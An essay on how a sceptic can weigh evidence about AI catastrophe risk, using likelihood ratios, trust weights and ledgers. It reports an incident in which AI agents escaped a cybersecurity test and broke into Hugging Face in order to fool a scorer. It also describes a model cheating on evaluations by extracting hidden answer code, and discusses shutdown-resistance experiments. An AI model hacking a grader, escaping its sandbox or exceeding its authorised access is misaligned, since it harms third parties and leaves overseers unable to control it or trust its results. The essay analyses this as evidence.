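A sceptic who accepts these figures should double her estimate of the risk, from 4% to 8%, if she goes from thinking rapid progress unlikely (25%) to thinking it likely (75%). That is a substantial change, so she can't dismiss rapid progress as irrelevant. But even if she became certain of rapid progress, her estimate would only rise to 10%. To go higher, she would need a reason to think rapid progress is more dangerous than the median expert believes, and benchmark scores don't provide one.

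The forecasts of catastrophe themselves are almost impossible to score. If the expert's 12% were spread evenly over the years from 2022 to 2100, the chance of catastrophe in the first four years would be about 0.6%, compared with about 0.1% for the superforecaster's 2.13%. Four years without a catastrophe therefore favour the superforecaster by a factor of only about 1.005, so neither believers nor sceptics can use the record so far to show whose forecast is better.

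Errors about progress might still be evidence about the forecasters' judgement. If someone was badly wrong about what AI systems would be able to do within three years, we should trust her less on what they will do within seventy. Trusting a 2% forecast less widens the range of plausible numbers, but a reader needs some other reason to choose the upper end. The direction of the error provides part of that reason if the forecaster reached 2% by expecting slow progress, but very little of it if she was expecting people to stop dangerous systems in time.

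## Which evidence about AI depends least on the distrusted community?

The sceptic can judge the evidence about AI item by item, because some of it hardly depends on the people she distrusts. For each item she can ask who chose what to examine, who could have published the opposite result, and which of the five steps in the case for catastrophe it bears on. The table ranks four kinds of evidence, starting with the kind that depends most on the worried community.

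| Evidence | Who chooses what to examine | Who could publish the opposite | Steps it mainly bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual arguments | Mostly worried writers | Any critic with enough time | 2 to 5 |
| Companies' tests of their own models | The company | Hardly anyone without the company's access | 1 to 3 |
| Outside measurements | The tester, within limits the company sets | Other testers with similar access | 1 and 2 |
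| Events that outsiders report | Nobody plans them, but someone decides to report them | The victim, the company responsible, investigators | 1, 2 and 4 |

The ranking is rough, because one event can reach her through several sources with different interests.

### An attack that the victim reported first

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had broken into part of its systems. The company concluded in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system, software that uses an AI model to plan and carry out actions by itself, had run the attack from start to finish. It didn't know whose model the system used.

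OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that an internal alert went off at OpenAI on 19 July, that the company found evidence on 20 July that its own agents had carried out the attack after escaping from a cybersecurity test, and that it said so publicly on 21 July. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published on 20 July, still relied on Hugging Face's account. In late August OpenAI published a full report, and METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI risk, published a joint analysis.

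The order of these announcements matters to the sceptic because, if OpenAI had spoken first, she could have suspected a safety team of looking for something alarming. But Hugging Face described the attack before it knew that an AI company had lost control of its own models, and it had little to gain from telling customers about a break-in. She has more reason to be careful with its advice that other firms keep a capable model they can run on their own machines than with its report of the intrusion, because Hugging Face hosts such models.

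What people now say about the attack combines several claims, and they don't all come from Hugging Face.

| Claim | Who vouches for it | Step |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system ran the break-in by itself | Hugging Face | 1 |
| OpenAI's agents did it, and OpenAI hadn't intended it | OpenAI | 2 |
| The agents were trying to find out how the test's scorer worked | METR and Redwood, using OpenAI's transcripts | 2 and 3 |
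| The attack is a major warning | One of the investigators | 2 to 5 |

From Hugging Face's evidence alone, the sceptic might have concluded that a criminal had misused a powerful tool. She needs OpenAI's word to conclude that the agents were doing something their developers didn't want. It would be odd for a company to confess falsely to breaking into another, so she can give OpenAI's word a fair amount of weight. But OpenAI (2026) also called the incident "unprecedented" and said that it involved state-of-the-art cyber capabilities, which might impress some customers. The admission that OpenAI took a week to notice wouldn't impress them, so she can trust it more than the description of the models' skill.

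OpenAI's 21 July statement that its security team had discovered the activity internally also deserves some caution. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August, that the company learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that they were already cancelled. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also missed several earlier signs that its models were escaping from tests.

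The agents' motives are even harder to establish. In July OpenAI wrote that its models had broken in to get the test's solutions. METR and Redwood concluded in August that the agents could already produce answers, and had attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had commissioned that analysis, limited it to the events of 7 to 13 July and supplied about 1,300 transcripts, although the activity leading up to the attack began in May. In both accounts, the agents pursued a good test result by means nobody had authorised, so the sceptic can rely on that much without choosing between them.

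In a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last one we get. This interpretation comes from the community the sceptic distrusts, but the event itself didn't, so she can accept that the attack happened and still disagree about what it means. For example, it offers evidence both for and against step 4, because OpenAI's monitoring missed the attack, but Hugging Face noticed and stopped it, partly with its own AI tools.

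### Did the set-up produce the behaviour?

The attack grew out of a laboratory experiment. Critics of such experiments often object that the set-up all but guaranteed the result, and here they could say that the models hacked because OpenAI told them to. Much about the set-up supports this objection. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' maximum hacking ability, so it reduced their tendency to refuse and left out the safeguards it uses in public products. It asked them to attempt advanced attacks, gave them far more computation than customers get, and included some tasks that may have been impossible. Forlini notes that OpenAI didn't publish the prompt.

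Some of OpenAI's figures fit this objection, because they show that the unauthorised cooperation happened mostly on the hardest tasks. The agents discussed tasks with one another on an improvised message board, and 93% of those tasks were among the hardest 22%.

To use invented figures, suppose that in an extreme test like this one, a system with unintended goals would break the rules 80% of the time and a well-behaved one 40% of the time. The likelihood ratio for unintended goals would be 2. In an ordinary office task, the figures might be 10% and 0.5%, giving a ratio of 20. An extreme set-up therefore weakens the evidence, but makes it worthless only if a well-behaved system would have broken the rules just as often. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks, rather than defending them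 as obedience.

METR had seen milder misbehaviour a few weeks earlier, when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models later involved in the attack. METR (2026) reported in June that it had caught this model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR itself raised the objection about set-ups, as it thinks that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. The sceptic therefore shouldn't assume that a model would cheat at the same rate under different instructions.

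### Incidents that nobody hears about

The incidents a sceptic hears about have also been selected. Newspapers don't report the tests in which nothing went wrong, so one incident shows that something can happen, but not how often.

Suppose the sceptic wants to know whether one test in 1,000 leads to a serious break-out or only one in 10,000. If companies ran 1,000 tests this year, the chance of at least one break-out is 63% at the higher rate and 10% at the lower, so hearing that there was one favours the higher rate by 6.6 to 1. If they ran 10,000 tests, the chances are almost 100% and 63%, and the ratio is only 1.6 to 1. She can't tell how alarming a single incident is unless she knows roughly how many tests there were.

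Companies can also keep incidents quiet. The public learned of the July attack quickly because the victim was another company, but a break-out that harmed no outsider might never have become public. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst. Such logs would be much more useful to the sceptic if they also counted the tests that ended without incident.

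### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

When AI companies release a model, they usually publish a system card, a document describing how they tested it. In the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judged the model's overall alignment risk very low and wrote that the model was not close to substituting for the company's researchers. Anthropic chose the tests, ran them and interpreted the results, so nobody else could easily have published a different conclusion.

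The sceptic should be careful about giving these reassurances extra weight. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for slower AI progress, so a calming report from his company may look like a statement against interest, which a biased source would seldom make. In its public risk report of August 2026, for example, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR was allowed to read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the speedup might plausibly have exceeded 2 overall. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a figure of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

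The public sentence may well have been true, but it left out how close the estimate was to Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes METR's judgment that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. Which answer would have suited Anthropic is also unclear, because looking fast would help it sell shares, but having set the threshold gave it a reason to stay below it.

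Some critics think that talk of existential risk feeds hype and attracts investment. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that it does. They think it more likely that ChatGPT attracted the investment and that worry about faster development followed. Even a sceptic who accepts this shouldn't treat a company's warning as an admission against its own interest, because the company may want to look powerful to investors and careful to governments.

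METR then made its own estimate after working with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The figure on Anthropic's index of benchmark scores was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's estimate supersedes the August reassurance but doesn't flatly contradict it. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the causes add up, AI alone raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7.

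### How far can she trust METR here?

METR depends less on the AI companies than their own staff do. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it free access to their models. But it exists to study dangers from AI, and Amodei has named it as a suitable outside evaluator, so the sceptic may well consider it part of the community she distrusts.

She also can't check its main result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The figure of 1.9 also relies partly on unreleased models (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*), so nobody can reproduce it from public ones. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that publishing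 the details would have helped others to go faster. His agreement adds little independent support, because he and METR looked at the same data.

If a sceptic gives METR a trust weight of 0.2 and thinks that an unreliable METR would have reported an acceleration whatever it found, its report can multiply her odds of an acceleration by at most 1.25. That suspicion is harder to maintain, though, because METR has doubted staff surveys both when they made the danger look larger and when they made it look smaller. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. An organisation that wanted to cause alarm could have put this number in its headline, but METR called the polls very weak evidence. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) had already objected to the sample size and framing of a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report.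 That survey had made the danger look smaller, and METR thought the report's argument had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration.

If a reliable organisation would play down the 12-fold figure 90% of the time and an alarmist one 30% of the time, METR's choice to play it down raises the sceptic's trust in METR from 20% to 43%. The largest factor by which its report can change her odds then rises from 1.25 to 1.75.

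METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but concluded that they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The result may also have surprised the people who produced it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator thezvi writes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. People who expect a small effect are less likely to have searched for a large one. But thezvi is alarmed about AI too, so a sceptic would do better to look for forecasts that the researchers published beforehand.

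### A measurement that its makers wouldn't vouch for

METR is best known for measuring time horizons. It gives a model many tasks, records how long people take to do each one, and estimates the length of task the model completes half the time. The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol went badly because the model cheated so much.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
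| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and the difference comes entirely from a decision about scoring. An organisation that wanted a frightening number could have published only the 270-hour estimate without inventing anything. METR published all three estimates, wrote that it considered none of them robust, and added that other evidence suggested the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The sceptic should believe METR's doubts about its own numbers, but those doubts aren't evidence that the model is weak, and quoting only the 11.3-hour estimate would also be selective.

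METR worked on this report under a confidentiality agreement with OpenAI, whose communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR says it changed no conclusions because of their review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on private information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

A veto of this kind can leave published reports as informative as they would be without it. Suppose that a test gives an alarming result 80% of the time if a model is dangerous and 30% of the time if it is safe, and that the company blocks half of all alarming reports. A published alarming report is still about 2.7 times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is safe, because the company blocks the same share of alarming reports in both cases. A reassuring report also keeps its full weight. If she knows that the tester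 ran the test and no report ever appears, she should multiply the odds of danger by 2.7, because the company blocks only alarming results. The veto would distort the published reports as well if testers softened their conclusions to get them approved.

METR updated its measurements in November 2026. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) includes the claim that those capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update includes longer and more open-ended tasks, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two on which the models did poorly. In one, the models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor,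 a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

Naam, a critic of AI forecasts, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer can mark them, whereas real work is messier. He uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Measured by the tasks that models complete 80% of the time, progress inside OpenAI between June and October was much slower than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. METR says its Anthropic estimate has the same weakness, because the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement. Since a worried organisation and one of its critics agree on this weakness, the sceptic can accept it without deciding which of them to trust.

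METR and Naam still disagree about how fast AI is improving, but both could be right, because METR's figure of 1.9 is about benchmark scores at Anthropic and Naam's main evidence is about everyday work at OpenAI. Naam says he uses little data from Anthropic because it hasn't published anything as detailed.

### Capability is only part of the case

Most of the evidence that depends little on the worried community is about what AI systems can do. This evidence can raise the sceptic's estimate only by a limited amount, because proving a step in the argument can at most divide her estimate by the probability she had already given that step. If her 2% estimate includes a 50% chance for step 1, becoming certain of that step would raise it only to 4%.

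Carlsmith's figures give a similar result. Replacing both his 65% for feasibility and his 80% for incentives to deploy with 100% would raise his overall estimate from roughly 5% to nearly 10%.

The July attack can raise her estimate a little further because it also bears on step 2. If it raised her probability for unintended goals from 40% to 60%, her original 2% would become 3%. She would have to judge how much she can infer about systems that seek lasting power from an attack in pursuit of a test score. Nobody died in the attack, and it gives her almost no information about step 5. For that step she has to rely mainly on arguments, the kind of evidence that depends most on the people she distrusts.

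### Do stories and home-made models count as evidence?

Some critics think the sceptic should leave those arguments out altogether. They say much of the case for imminent danger consists of stories about the future and forecasting models built by the people telling them. A coherent story proves nothing, because someone else can tell an equally coherent one with a different ending. A model isn't much better if its author can choose assumptions that give the desired answer. These critics want evidence that has survived wider scrutiny and replication, especially before governments take drastic action.

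A skilled writer could produce a gripping story of disaster whether or not disaster was likely, so the sceptic should give the story itself a likelihood ratio close to 1. But a scenario can also contain predictions. *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, combined a story about very rapid progress with forecasting models, and people can now compare it with events. According to thezvi, the acceleration at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario's timeline, while Naam finds that progress in everyday work at OpenAI is far behind it. They are checking different predictions, and neither comparison settles whether the scenario is right overall. But because the predictions could turn out to be wrong, the sceptic can learn from checking them even if she distrusts the people who made them.

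The critics' demand for replicated results suits some purposes better than others. A government might reasonably require them before it closes an industry. But if the sceptic required them before changing her probability at all, she would be giving every argument without them a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, which means treating it as no evidence either way. She would also have to ignore the arguments on her own side, since no replicated experiment shows that people will stop a dangerous AI system in time.

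A sceptic can measure how much an author's choice of numbers could have changed a forecast. Suppose a forecast multiplies ten numbers together, and the author could have defended values 1.2 times higher or lower for each. Raising all ten would make the answer about six times larger, and lowering them all would make it about six times smaller, so the author could have reached any answer within a 38-fold range. Carlsmith's range, from about 1% to 40%, is about as wide. A sceptic who suspects him of leaning towards alarm can use his low values and, if she accepts his list of steps, still get about 1%.

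## What can a sceptic do in practice?

After setting out his doubts about AI risk, Sempere admitted that other people's object-level arguments might no longer be able to change his mind. A reader in that position can still investigate a claim herself, compare predictions with events and look for people she has separate reasons to trust. Each method takes time and can mislead her.

### Investigating one narrow claim

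Karnofsky describes the most demanding method in *Minimal-trust investigations*. The investigator stops relying on other people's judgement and studies the case for and against one claim until she can keep up with experts on it. Karnofsky says this is always far more work than reading both sides of a debate, and thinks most people have never done it.

Karnofsky's main example comes from the early years of GiveWell, which evaluates charities. The usual case for insecticide-treated bed nets was that they cost a few dollars and that randomised trials had shown they save lives. A review of the trials estimated that the nets saved 5.6 lives a year for every 1,000 children protected. He read the whole review and many of the trials behind it. In some of them, staff had visited homes daily or weekly to check that people were using the nets, which charities don't do. The last trial had ended in 2001,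 and none had tested the long-lasting nets that charities were handing out. GiveWell therefore needed separate evidence on how many people were using their nets and whether mosquitoes had become resistant to the insecticide.

Some people told GiveWell that malaria fell wherever charities distributed nets. In at least one case, the malaria figures behind this claim were estimates, and whoever calculated them had assumed that nets reduce malaria, so the figures couldn't count as further evidence that nets work. The case for nets still held up fairly well, though Karnofsky continued to worry about insecticide resistance. He calls this an exception, because most of GiveWell's investigations left much more doubt.

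Our sceptic could do the same with one published experiment, perhaps one in which an AI system resisted shutdown. She would read the original report, get the exact instructions the researchers gave the system, rerun the experiment, and then change the wording to see whether the behaviour persists. She would first have to learn some machine learning, which could take months. She should pick the experiment at random from a list of those the case relies on. Otherwise the worried community will point her to the one that holds up best, and the critics to the one that holds up worst.

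However well she does this, she will have checked only one experiment. Karnofsky gets more out of such work by using it to decide whom to trust. He looks for people who reason well about the part of a subject he has studied, then trusts them somewhat on the rest. They must be thoughtful and responsive, but they don't have to agree with him. He can misjudge people if he has misunderstood the part he studied, or if someone with a good grasp of the whole subject never looked into that part.

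His description of the ideal person to trust includes an obsessive dedication to the topic, but in AI risk, where unconvinced people leave early, the most dedicated will mostly be believers. The sceptic should rely more on the other criteria: that the person does minimal-trust investigations too and takes an interest in every school of thought.

The sceptic can also do a much easier check, which takes no technical knowledge. When one writer criticises another for saying something, she can look up the original to see whether the criticism is fair. Karnofsky sometimes does this and is surprised by how often the criticism is unfair. By checking writers on both sides, she can learn how carefully they treat opponents, but this isn't evidence about AI.

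### Drawing arguments by lot

A reader who follows recommendations sees the arguments that somebody thought would impress her. Trammell's essay, *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, considers what would happen if we chose the listeners at random. One reader can't do that, but she can choose the arguments at random:

1. She lists arguments for the claim from places with different interests, such as worried forums, academic journals, company reports and critics who summarise the case before attacking it.
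2. She merges entries that make the same point, so that a popular argument doesn't get several chances.
3. She draws eight with a random number generator and reads all of them, including the dull ones.
4. She scores each one before she finds out who wrote it or how other people rated it.

She then does the same for arguments against the claim.

In nshepperd's model, arguments for a true claim score 1.05 on average and those for a false one 0.95. Eight randomly chosen arguments that average 1.05 have a combined likelihood ratio of about 2.7, whether the community wrote ten arguments or a thousand. When an advocate picked the best four, the ratio depended heavily on how many there were to choose from. In practice the sceptic won't know the two averages, and the eight arguments may share assumptions, so she should treat 2.7 as an illustration.

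Random sampling has a serious drawback, because most arguments on any subject are mediocre. Someone who wants to know whether a theorem is true should read the best proof, even if a thousand amateurs have published bad ones. The sceptic can still use the random sample when she reads the best argument. It gives her a rough idea of how strong a typical argument is, which she needs to know to correct for the optimizer's curse.

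She also can't find an argument that nobody has written. A member of Sempere's forecasting group suggested that people who dismiss the risk at first sight would probably give weak reasons if asked why, but might build a much more competitive case if forced to work on it for years.

### Finding the best opponent

She can get closer to those missing arguments by looking for the few critics who did spend years on them. She can ask worried researchers which critic they find hardest to answer, and ask critics which worried author they would recommend. These questions give each side less opportunity to offer her a weak opponent.

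Reading the two cases in full is better than watching their authors debate. Sempere paraphrases some committed believers as saying that every newcomer rejects the case for a different reason, so believers can convince each one, but only by discussing that person's objections. He points out that a believer could win all these separate conversations even if the evidence as a whole didn't favour the claim.

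As a made-up example, suppose twenty newcomers each have a different objection, and each objection independently has a 5% chance of being correct and fatal to the case. The believer has practised answering all twenty, so the newcomers nearly always give way, even though there is a 64% chance that at least one of their objections is both correct and fatal.

The setting may also affect her judgement. Sempere noticed that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many of the worried researchers live, often become more worried. He suspects social pressure, and says that people become more receptive to many beliefs, true or false, when separated from their normal surroundings. They may also have met people there who knew more. The sceptic can't easily tell these explanations apart, so she should do her scoring at home, before discussing what she has read, and review her scores a few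 weeks later.

This method fails if she mistakes the opponent who writes best for the one with the strongest arguments. It takes less work than a minimal-trust investigation, but it depends on her ability to compare two cases, and she may have almost no such ability on technical points.

### Can a source earn back her trust?

With a trust weight of 0.2 in Noor and Yang's formula, testimony from a community with one shared fault can multiply the sceptic's odds by at most 1.25. She can raise this limit by giving the community tests that a reliable source would nearly always pass and an unreliable one would often fail.

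Suppose a reliable source passes a check with probability 0.95 and an unreliable one with probability 0.5. Each pass multiplies the odds that the source is reliable by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. If the checks are independent, this happens:

| Checks passed | Trust weight | Ceiling on testimony |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 7.2 |

A single failed check divides the odds that a source is reliable by ten, because a reliable source fails 5% of the time and an unreliable one 50%. A source that passes four checks and fails one ends with a trust weight of 0.25, only slightly higher than its starting weight.

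To test a source, a sceptic should first find strong counter-evidence elsewhere and then see whether the source reports it. This can reveal omissions, which fact-checking misses. Yudkowsky's salesman never says anything untrue about the box, so he would pass a fact-check as often as an honest adviser would. Each pass would then have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the sceptic's trust would stay at 0.2 after a hundred of them.

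The 2022 forecasting tournament is an example. The organisers later scored its 169 participants' forecasts on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, participants, especially superforecasters, had underestimated AI progress. Language models did much better than they expected on the MATH, MMLU and QuALITY benchmarks. A worried writer has an obvious reason to quote this, because the superforecasters were the less worried group. But the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. A writer who cites only the first result to discredit the superforecasters fails the check, as does a reassuring writer who cites only the second.

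The tournament record is less useful for deciding which group to trust about catastrophe. The two groups were equally accurate over three years, so the sceptic has little reason to prefer either, and the tournament questions were much easier to settle than one about the year 2100.

She needs to run these checks fairly. If she picks a piece of counter-evidence because she already knows the source left it out, the source is certain to fail. Five checks on one essay may all depend on a single decision by its author, in which case five passes provide little more evidence than one. To learn about a community, she has to check several of its members. She should also decide beforehand what counts as reporting the evidence, since a writer can mention an awkward result in half a sentence without discussing it.

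Even a fair set of checks can't detect an honest mistake. The 0.5 in the calculation is appropriate only if every unreliable source tends to leave things out. But a community that reports all the counter-evidence it knows of may still share a false assumption about how AI systems acquire goals, and it would pass each check 95% of the time. Suppose the sceptic initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the community is reliable, 40% that it is selective and 40% that it is honestly mistaken. Five passes nearly rule out selectivity, but they raise her trust only to 0.32 and the ceiling to about 1.5. More passes can't raise the ceiling above 1.5. To raise it further, she would have to test the assumption itself, which brings her back to the minimal-trust investigation.

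### Writing down what would change her mind

The participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration looked together for questions whose answers would change their minds. A sceptic can do this alone by writing down a possible observation, a date, whose report of it she would trust, and how probable the observation is if the claim is true and if it is false.

For example, suppose she starts at 5%, and a team with no ties to the worried community announces in advance that it will test whether an AI system resists shutdown under ordinary instructions. She thinks a positive result is 60% likely if AI will cause the catastrophe and 20% likely if it won't. A positive result therefore has a ratio of 60 to 20, or 3, and would raise her estimate to 13.6%. A negative result has a ratio of 40 to 80, or 0.5, and would lower it to 2.6%. She expects a positive result 22% of the time, so the two possible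 estimates, weighted by their probabilities, average 5%, as they should.

People often write down only the result that would raise their estimate. Her choice of 60% and 20% also commits her to halving her odds if nothing happens. If that seems too much, one of her percentages is wrong, and she finds this out before the result can influence her.

The record also keeps her from reinterpreting the result afterwards. Greenberg and M., in *How to sort evidence from B.S.*, recommend judging any observation by its likelihood ratio. They warn against asking whether one can still explain it, because people can often explain away evidence that counts against their view. If the experiment finds resistance to shutdown, the sceptic will be able to think of an innocent explanation, but the 20% in her note from before the experiment should already allow for it.

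Such a note takes little time to write but can easily be too vague to use. "I'll worry more if AI gets dangerous", for example, would fit almost any future. If she later discovers a flaw in the experiment that she hadn't thought of, it makes sense to change the ratio of 3, provided that she writes down the reason and asks whether she would have made the same change if the result had gone the other way.

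### Moving now on evidence she expects

A sceptic who has listed what would change her mind may decide to keep her current view until those things happen. Carlsmith thinks this is often a mistake. When GPT-4 was new, he wrote about people who dismissed AI risk until an impressive model came out and then became much more worried. Their reaction makes sense if the model surprised them, but if they had expected it, they should have been worried already.

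Carlsmith's example uses GPT-6, then a future model. Someone is 80% sure that it will be "scary smart". If it is, she would put the probability of existential catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Her probability today should therefore be:

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

But it is hard to be frightened by a model that doesn't exist yet. She might guess that its arrival would raise her estimate to only 20%, which puts today's estimate at 18%. When the model arrives, her estimate jumps to 50%, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

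This limits how much anyone should expect to become more worried. The chance that a sceptic's probability will ever reach x times its current value can't be more than 1/x. At 5%, she should think it at most 50% likely that she will ever reach 10%, and at most 10% likely that she will ever reach 50%. If the chance of reaching 50% were higher, her expected future estimate would be above 5% even if she ended at zero in every other case. The limit also applies to believers. Someone who is 99.99% sure of doom should see at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

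Carlsmith applies this to people who say they will keep their probability of doom below one in a thousand until the case for it gets proper academic recognition, such as a paper in *Nature*. If they think such a paper is 10% likely within a few years, and would go above 1% when they saw it, that possibility alone should already put their estimate above one in a thousand. Critics who want replicated results before they take AI risk seriously can do the same calculation for whatever result they are waiting for.

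Carlsmith made the mistake himself. He estimated a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that the relevant AI systems would be feasible by then. Together these implied that, faced with such systems, he would be about 92% confident of avoiding catastrophe. When he imagined facing them, he found that he would be more frightened than that, and he more than doubled his 5% estimate soon after publishing it.

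He also explains that, contrary to a common misunderstanding, a good reasoner can sometimes predict which way her beliefs will move. Suppose a boat is on a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of dying is 8%. They can be 80% sure that they will see no sign and that their risk will rise to 10%. This is consistent because the other 20% of the time the risk falls to zero, which keeps the average at 8%. Similarly, a sceptic who expects powerful AI but thinks it will probably be safe should expect to become slightly more worried as it gets closer, but not to end up thinking that disaster is 50% likely.

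To use the method, she lists the developments she considers likely over the next few years, asks what her estimate would be after each, and averages those estimates, weighting each by how likely she thinks the development is. If the average is above her present estimate, she should raise it now.

The result is only as reliable as the future reactions she imagines. Carlsmith gives the example of a person afraid of flying who knows she will think a crash more likely once she is on the plane. She shouldn't adopt that higher estimate today. Similarly, the sceptic can be nearly certain that somebody will publish a more polished essay on AI risk next year and that it will impress her. Since this would happen whether or not the claim was true, she has no reason to change her estimate now or when she reads the essay. Carlsmith usually trusts his future self, who will have seen more, but he describes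 this as a judgement call.

She also shouldn't let an old estimate stop her from changing her mind. If she said 0.1% last year and the evidence now seems to support 10%, the rule implies that she should have thought such a change very unlikely. Carlsmith advises saying "oops" and using the better number. He doubts that people's quick estimates, especially very small ones, ever came with worked-out expectations about the future.

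### Keeping a ledger

Carlsmith reports that his level of concern varies from day to day. Katja Grace suggested to him that people may only be able to keep part of their evidence in mind at once. A written ledger helps because it keeps all the evidence on the page. Each row contains one piece of evidence and its likelihood ratio, and the sceptic multiplies her starting odds by every ratio.

The following ledger is an illustration, with invented ratios. The sceptic starts at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and has three items:

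- The worried community's arguments and warnings, taken together. At face value they have a ratio of 9. She gives the community a trust weight of 0.2, so she uses the ceiling of 1.25.
- An independent result, such as the experiment on shutdown, if it came out positive. Its ratio is 3.
- A failed prediction by the worried side. She thinks the prediction had a 45% chance of failing if the claim is true and a 75% chance if it is false, a ratio of 0.6.

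| Item | Ratio | Her estimate so far | With the community at face value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 5% | 5% |
| Community's case | 1.25 (face value 9) | 6.2% | 32% |
| Independent result | 3 | 16.5% | 59% |
| Failed prediction | 0.6 | 10.6% | 46% |

She ends at 10.6%. She would have ended at 46% if she had taken the community's case at face value, and stayed at 5% if she had ignored all three items. Her distrust has a large effect, but she still doubles her estimate.

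Most of the inputs are guesses, so she should change them one at a time to see which ones matter.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Start at 1% | 2.2% |
| Start at 10% | 20% |
| Give the community's case a ratio of 1 | 8.7% |
| Raise its ceiling to 7.2 after five passed checks | 40% |
| Halve the independent result's ratio to 1.5 | 5.6% |
| Double it to 6 | 19% |
| Leave out the failed prediction | 16.5% |

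At her present level of distrust, it hardly matters whether she gives the community's case the ceiling of 1.25 or no weight at all, so studying her friend's essay for another evening would change little. Her starting point and the independent result matter much more. The trust checks could matter most, if she is right that the community is either reliable or selective. If it could also be honestly mistaken, with the probabilities given earlier, passing five checks raises the ceiling to only about 1.5 and her answer to about 12%.

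### Counting the same thing twice

A sceptic who keeps a ledger can easily count the same evidence several times. If three newspapers report the independent experiment and she gives each article its own row with a ratio of 3, her answer rises from 10.6% to 52%, though she has learned about only one experiment. The mistake is harder to notice when an essay from the community relies on the same experiment, or when two research groups use the same data. For each new row, she should ask how surprising it would be if she already knew everything in the rows above. A second article about a known experiment would be no surprise, so its ratio is 1.

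Her starting estimate can also overlap with the rows. If she took her 5% from the median in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, it already reflects whatever the respondents thought of the community's arguments, so adding a row for those arguments counts some of them twice. She could instead start from an estimate she held before she heard the arguments, if she can remember one.

The sceptic also decides what goes into the ledger, so she can select evidence as easily as any advocate. This ledger has a row for a failed prediction by the worried side but none for the superforecasters' failure to foresee AI progress. Adding that failure with a ratio of 1.2 would bring her estimate to 12.4%. She would be safer fixing a rule in advance, such as entering every relevant result she comes across in a given month, whichever side it helps.

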